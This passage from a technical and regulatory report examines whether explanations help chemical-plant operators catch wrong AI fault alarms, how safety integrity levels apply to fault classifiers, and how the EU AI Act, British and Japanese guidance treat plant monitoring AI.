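This result suggests that most operators would learn little about a model from such a display. However, an operator who forms a judgment from the usual sensors can use it as an independent check on the model's answer.

Experiments on simulated plants come closer to real alarm handling. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) found that participants who concentrated on following the AI's recommendations were also more aware of the state of the process. Those who deviated further from the recommended value took longer to stabilize the plant. Both correlations are to be expected when the advice is good, and they don't show what participants would do with bad advice. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) compared four kinds of support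 on a simulated formaldehyde plant and looked for operator behaviour that predicts a correct response to an alarm. A correct response is the right outcome to measure, but the study compared whole packages of support and didn't isolate the effect of explanations.

The more direct experiments come from other fields. In *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026) asked 57 people with some knowledge of AI to check 20 alerts about possible cyberattacks on drone networks. The classifier was right on 14 alerts and wrong on six. The researchers mixed high-confidence and low-confidence verdicts so that participants could not use the classifier's confidence to tell whether it was right. One group saw only the verdict, another had a dashboard with SHAP scores and other explanations, and the third could ask a language model about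 the same material.

| | No explanation | Dashboard | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the classifier | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Relative self-reliance | 57% | 29% | 11% |
| Correct final decisions | 62% | 74% | 71% |

Participants rated the chat as slightly more useful than the dashboard (4.10 against 3.90) and trusted the two about equally (4.23 against 4.20). But when chat users were right at first and the classifier was wrong, they kept their own answer in only 11% of cases.

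If each decision was simply to accept or reject the verdict, the table implies that participants accepted about 76% of correct verdicts without explanations and 93% with either kind. They accepted about 70% of wrong verdicts with the dashboard or no explanation, and 80% with the chat. By this calculation, the dashboard led people to accept more correct verdicts without changing how often they accepted wrong ones. The drop in self-reliance looks worse, but each person's score is based on at most six alerts. By either measure, neither display made people better at rejecting wrong verdicts.

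The used-car experiment gives a similar result with more participants. Mishra and colleagues showed some of them a short written explanation with the advice. The table combines this with the separate assessments of photographs and technical data.

| What participants saw | Followed right advice | Rejected wrong advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall advice | 67.8% | 43.8% | 61.8% |
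| Overall advice, explained | 71.9% | 40.0% | 63.9% |
| Overall advice and separate assessments | 72.1% | 36.4% | 63.1% |
| Overall advice and separate assessments, all explained | 77.4% | 35.4% | 66.9% |

Averaged over both kinds of advice, explanations raised the share of correct advice that participants followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong advice they rejected fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, which could be due to chance. Accuracy improved because participants agreed with the AI more often, and it was right three times out of four. The explanations gave reasons to accept the AI's conclusion, which probably made them more persuasive than a plain chart of sensor trends would be.

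*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) states the more optimistic finding in its title. This is compatible with the drone and used-car experiments, where performance also improved without any sign that people had become better at recognizing errors. Better performance alone therefore doesn't establish that explanations let an operator tell which alarms are wrong.

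The distinction matters more in a chemical plant because most alarms there may be false, as in the earlier example where only about 9% of flagged samples were real faults. If the acceptance rates from the drone experiment applied to 100 such alarms, the chat would lead operators to act on one or two more real faults and about nine more false alarms. That could still be worthwhile if missed faults are very harmful and needless checks are easy, but not if acting on an alarm means cutting the feed.

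Some measures have worked better than explanations. Raees and Papangelis report positive effects for cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they accept advice, for instance by asking for their own answer first. They also list second opinions as helpful, although Mishra and colleagues cite an experiment in which a disagreeing second opinion reduced reliance on both correct and incorrect advice. A control-room display could show the trends first and the classifier's label only after the operator has named a likely cause. This would suit a slow fault but would get in the way, perhaps dangerously, during an alarm flood.

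This evidence has limits. Of the 22 experiments in the review, 20 tested laypeople and seven used a simulated AI system. An experienced operator knows the plant far better than most people know used cars, and might notice that an explanation makes no physical sense. Mishra and colleagues cite one study in which inconsistencies within an explanation reduced reliance specifically on wrong answers. Explanations can help when they make the error visible and the reader knows enough to see it. Still, the general premise that explanations let operators identify wrong alarms is the weakest of the four.

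### Readable models or tested reliability

Some researchers would use only readable models for high-stakes decisions, rather than explain opaque ones afterwards. Rudin, whose 2019 paper inspired Nguyen and Chioua's path network, argues that a separate explanation of an opaque model must be wrong in some cases, because an explanation that always matched the model could replace it. A readable model removes this source of error. The EXPLAIN Project's guidebook is less strict, but advises companies to consider whether rules, statistical models or human expertise would already be good enough.

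Operators can miss mistakes even in a calculation they can read, as the smearing in PCA contribution plots shows. A better argument for readable models is that some of them produce claims an operator can check in the plant. If *LaplaceDiag* reports that a cooling valve has a fifth of its usual effect, a crew can move the valve and watch the temperature. Mishra and colleagues cite research suggesting that people's reliance depends more on whether they can verify a claim independently than on whether it comes with an explanation. A classifier nobody can read could also produce such a claim if its designers attached a suitable test to each fault label.

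The opposite view is that tested reliability is enough. If a system is more accurate than its user, the user does best by following it, with or without an explanation. The used-car experiment supports this, because anyone who followed all the AI's advice would have been right 75% of the time, but no group averaged more than 66.9%. When participants overruled the AI, they were wrong more than twice as often as they were right. Mishra and colleagues also cite an analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The EXPLAIN Project itself recommends that companies consider explainability only after the model performs well.

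This view is persuasive when a model's reliability is known. In the used-car experiment, the researchers knew the AI was right 75% of the time because they had selected the cars to produce that rate. A plant manager has no comparable figure for a deep fault classifier, since the published studies include no long trial in a working chemical plant. Anyone who judges classifiers by their tested reliability should therefore be as reluctant to depend on today's classifiers as someone who demands readable models.

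A classifier can still be useful before it has such a record, if a wrong label does little harm. When an alarm sends a crew to test a valve, the test checks the diagnosis, so the alarm can be useful even if the operator doesn't trust the network. When reactor cooling is failing and there are only minutes to act, a crew can't test the valve and an explanation is hard to read in time. Protection then has to come from a shutdown system that doesn't depend on the classifier.

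## What safety standards and law require

Safety standards require a company to prove little about a fault classifier that only advises an operator, and a great deal about one that shuts the plant down. Even for a shutdown, the company needs evidence that the system works but doesn't have to explain each output.

### Advice, alarm and shutdown

When the classifier is used only to advise operators, its label appears beside the ordinary alarms, and the plant's safety analysis assumes that the classifier prevents no accidents. The company mainly has to make sure that the classifier doesn't cause harm, for instance by leading operators to believe that a genuine alarm is false.

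With a formal alarm, the operator must have a set response and enough time to carry it out, and engineers count on that response when they calculate the plant's risk. Suppose a reactor loses its cooling once in ten years, the relief valve fails to prevent an explosion in 1% of those cases, and the company accepts one explosion in 200,000 years (all invented figures). Without the classifier, the shutdown system may fail in at most 0.5% of cases:

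$$\frac{1/200{,}000}{0.1\times0.01}=0.005$$

If the company assumes that the classifier's alarm and the operator's response will prevent the explosion nine times out of ten, it can accept a cheaper shutdown system that fails in 5% of cases. If the alarm is in fact useless, the plant can expect an explosion every 20,000 years, ten times as often as the company assumed. The company needs much better evidence for an alarm than for advice because it has weakened other protection in return. IEC 61511, the international safety standard for process plants, limits the possible damage by capping the risk reduction a company can claim for protection that runs on the ordinary control system at a factor of ten.

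A classifier used for shutdown stops the process automatically. No operator can catch a mistake, so the whole shutdown function has to meet a safety integrity level.

### Safety integrity levels

Functional safety is the part of a plant's safety that depends on a system acting correctly when needed. IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems, and IEC 61511 applies its principles to process plants. Both grade a safety function by its average probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that it fails to act when needed.

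| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 |

These bands apply to functions that the plant needs no more than once a year. Functions that it needs more often have limits on dangerous failures per hour instead.

The probability covers the whole chain from sensor to valve. A simple part that has hidden failures at a rate of λ per year and is tested every T years contributes about λT/2. A shutdown valve that averages one hidden failure in 50 years and is tested yearly contributes 0.02/2 = 0.01. If the sensor adds 0.005 and the electronics 0.001, the total is 0.016, which falls in SIL 1. Testing the valve every three months would lower the total to 0.0085, which falls in SIL 2.

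To comply with the standards, a safety function needs more than a low calculated probability of failure. The standards also limit how far the function may depend on a single device, and they require a controlled process for specifying, building, checking and changing it. This process is meant to prevent systematic failures, such as those caused by programming errors, which the calculation doesn't cover.

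Neither standard requires a system to explain each shutdown. Such a rule was hardly needed, because conventional shutdown logic is easy to read. A typical example stops the feed if two of three thermometers read above a limit.

### Why missing 5% of known faults is not SIL 1

A classifier that misses 5% of the faults in its test has not been shown to meet SIL 1, even though a failure probability of 0.05 would fall in the middle of the SIL 1 band. If 0.05 were its actual failure probability, the classifier would account for half of the permitted 0.1, before counting the sensors and the valve.

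Most published detection rates are calculated per sample, so a classifier can reach 95% even if it takes two hours to detect each fault. That classifier fails on every demand if the reactor has to stop within ten minutes.

The figure also leaves out faults that are not on the list. Say one dangerous event in ten comes from such a fault, and the classifier misses 60% of those. The overall probability of failure is then

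$$0.9\times0.05+0.1\times0.6=0.105$$

which is outside even the lowest band. The 60% is invented, and a company has no good way to measure the real figure in advance.

Engineers who multiply failure probabilities can underestimate how often two protections fail together if both rely on the same sensor. If an alarm fails in 10% of cases and the classifier in 5%, and the failures are independent, both fail together in 0.5% of cases. But if they read the same thermometer and it is broken in 2% of cases, they fail together in at least 2% of cases, four times the calculated figure.

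Systematic errors are probably the hardest problem. A crew can find a seized valve through regular tests and repair it, but a network that misses a certain pattern of readings will miss it every time, and so will an identical backup. Engineers can test for such errors, but by the earlier formula, they need 29 demands without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the probability of failure on demand is below 0.1. If the plant needs the function at most once a year, that takes at least 29 years. Simulating demands is much quicker, but it shows only how the classifier handles simulated faults.

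Probability of failure on demand does not measure false alarms either. A false alarm rate of 1% would mean about five false alarms a day, and each could cause a needless shutdown.

A company can avoid much of this by allowing the classifier to stop the plant early but not to block or delay the conventional shutdown. If the classifier misses a fault, the plant is no worse protected than before. The company still has to keep false shutdowns rare, because stopping and restarting a plant is also hazardous.

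### Guidance on AI in safety functions

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 gives little guidance on neural networks. It lists AI-based fault correction among its software techniques and advises against it from SIL 2 upward. The main guidance written for AI is a technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard a system that uses AI, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. As the certification company Nemko points out, a technical report gives advice and sets no mandatory requirements.

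TR 5469 grades AI by how it is used, and its grades fit the roles of a fault classifier fairly well. A classifier that triggers a shutdown is part of the safety function and makes its decisions automatically, which is the most demanding use. An advisory classifier is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly. For example, if bad advice makes a reactor overheat twice as often, the shutdown system has to work twice as often, and accidents become twice as likely even though the shutdown system is unchanged.

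The report also sorts AI technology by whether existing safety standards can deal with it. Engineers can assess some models by the usual methods. Others need additional evidence, and for the rest no known set of methods is sufficient. A deep fault classifier would need at least the additional evidence. The report also discusses robustness, changes in the operating environment, transparency and explainability. The last two can help engineers find weaknesses, but they don't replace testing or an independent safeguard.

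ISO/IEC TS 22440, a series of technical specifications, is meant to turn this advice into requirements. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards body's entry for Part 1, describes requirements for the same three uses of AI, to be applied together with existing functional safety standards. Part 2 gives guidance, according to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, and Part 3 gives examples. Part 3 was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to the ISO/IEC project entry. A company designing a shutdown classifier in late 2026 therefore has advice and drafts to work from, but no settled AI standard to certify against.

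### When the EU AI Act covers a plant monitor

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 applies most of its requirements to "high-risk" systems. A plant monitor can qualify as high-risk through the list of uses in the Act's Annex III or through EU product law. In either case, it will normally have to be a "safety component".

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) clarified that term in July 2026. A component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or to property, or if its failure would endanger them. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, determines the intended purpose. Tools used only for non-safety aspects of efficiency, convenience or user assistance don't qualify, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. A vendor therefore can't avoid the rules by calling a shutdown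 classifier an efficiency tool, but the wording of the manual could determine whether an advisory classifier qualifies.

Chemical plants are not on the Annex III list. Its entry for critical infrastructure covers digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. In the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI systems* (2026), gas supply includes the refining and treatment of natural gas, but not oil refining. A member state must also have designated the operator as a critical entity, as the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* explains. One of the deep belief networks was tested on a simulated unit that removes acid gases from natural gas. A real unit of this kind could meet these conditions, but a plant that makes solvents or plastics could not.

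The Commission's examples leave it unclear when a system that only advises people is high-risk. The Commission classes a system that detects anomalies in a power grid to support decisions about shutdown procedures as high-risk. It doesn't class a system that warns the grid's control centre of a coming outage that way, although this also advises a person, because it is one precaution among several and "does not act on itself". The Commission adds that a false warning creates no outage, but it doesn't consider that an operator might act on the warning and make matters worse.

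Most chemical plants could come under the Act only through product law. According to the European Commission, the AI must be a regulated product or a safety component of one, and the product must require a third-party conformity assessment, an outside check that it meets the rules. The relevant laws cover products such as pressure equipment and equipment for explosive atmospheres, but they don't include the Seveso III Directive, the EU's law on major accidents at chemical sites. A classifier can therefore be a safety component of a particular reactor vessel, but not of a whole chemical site, because the site is not a product.

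| Use of the classifier | Likely status under the Act |
|---|---|
| Suggests fault labels in a solvent plant with separate alarms and shutdowns | Probably not high-risk |
| Predicts runaway pressure in a vessel and triggers its shutdown | High-risk through product law, if the vessel needs third-party assessment |
| Directly protects a gas-treatment unit run by a designated critical entity | High-risk through Annex III |
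| Predicts maintenance for a gas pipeline with independent safety systems | Not high-risk, by the Commission's own example |

The solvent plant is the least certain case. The product law chapter of the European Commission's draft guidelines gives "detecting abnormal system behaviour" as an example of a safety function, which would describe almost any fault detector. If the detector belongs to a regulated pressure vessel and its maker sells it as protection against accidents, it may still be covered even though its role is advisory. The guidelines can't settle the question, because they were a draft open for comment until 23 July 2026 and, as the Commission notes, only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

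### What the Act asks of a high-risk classifier

Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The provider must supply instructions that state the system's purpose, its accuracy and when it may fail. The instructions must also include information that helps explain an output, "where applicable". A provider could comply by supplying a calibrated score, clear limits and good training material, without attribution scores for every alarm.

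Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the system be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, override its output and stop it. They must also be aware that people tend to rely too much on automated advice. The article mentions interpretation tools as one aid to reading the output correctly, but it doesn't prescribe any. Article 26 requires the company using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These requirements don't ensure that those people will recognize a wrong alarm, which the experiments with explanations suggest is difficult.

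Article 86 of the EU AI Act grants a right to an explanation of individual decisions, but it wouldn't help an operator. The right belongs to people whom a decision significantly affects, and it covers only systems listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure. The Act therefore requires oversight and evidence for a high-risk plant monitor, but not an explanation of each fault label.

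The July 2026 amendments postponed Articles 13, 14 and 26 without changing them. They apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Annex III list and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by product law. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly. It isn't obvious whether retraining a classifier for a new production mode would count as a significant change.

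The European Parliament and Council also gave the Commission until 2 August 2027 to specify where product law already protects people equally well, so that some of the AI Act's duties can be limited. For AI in machinery, such as a compressor, the Commission must instead write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation.

### Britain and Japan

Britain has no equivalent of the EU's AI Act for chemical plants. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) applies the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974, which sets goals without prescribing the technology. A company whose use of AI affects safety at work has to assess the risk and reduce it "so far as is reasonably practicable". It needs evidence that it has done so, and a display explaining the AI's decisions would count only as far as it reduced the risk. HSE plans new guidance on AI for 2026/27 and is studying how leaving mental work to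 AI affects people in major-hazard industries.

The usual methods of risk assessment, such as the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), may not be enough for AI. In a HAZOP, a team asks what would happen if each flow, temperature or pressure in the plant deviated from its intended value. Chambers (2025), presenting research at HSE, argues that such methods suit conventional systems but miss risks specific to AI, including dependence on training data and gradual changes in the process. Chambers proposes adapting the methods instead of replacing them. The presentation doesn't necessarily represent HSE policy.

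Japan has guidance written specifically for petroleum and chemical plants, the *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes, 2021). Three ministries and agencies issued this second edition partly because plants are ageing and experienced safety staff are scarce. The guidelines are not legally binding. The Fire and Disaster Management Agency's *Revision of Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability* lists the changes from the first edition, including seven worked examples and a clearer link between assessing the AI and assessing the plant by HAZOP.

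In a presentation on the guidelines, the Liaison Council said it expects AI to make decisions and respond to problems in plants eventually, but mainly to support human judgment for now. One worked example from the Fire and Disaster Management Agency is a model that estimates, between inspections, how much corrosion has thinned a pipe wall. Maintenance engineers combine the estimate with other sensor data to decide whether to measure the wall. A measurement will reveal the error if the model wrongly predicts a thin wall, but if it wrongly predicts a sound wall and the engineers agree, the error may go unnoticed until the next inspection.
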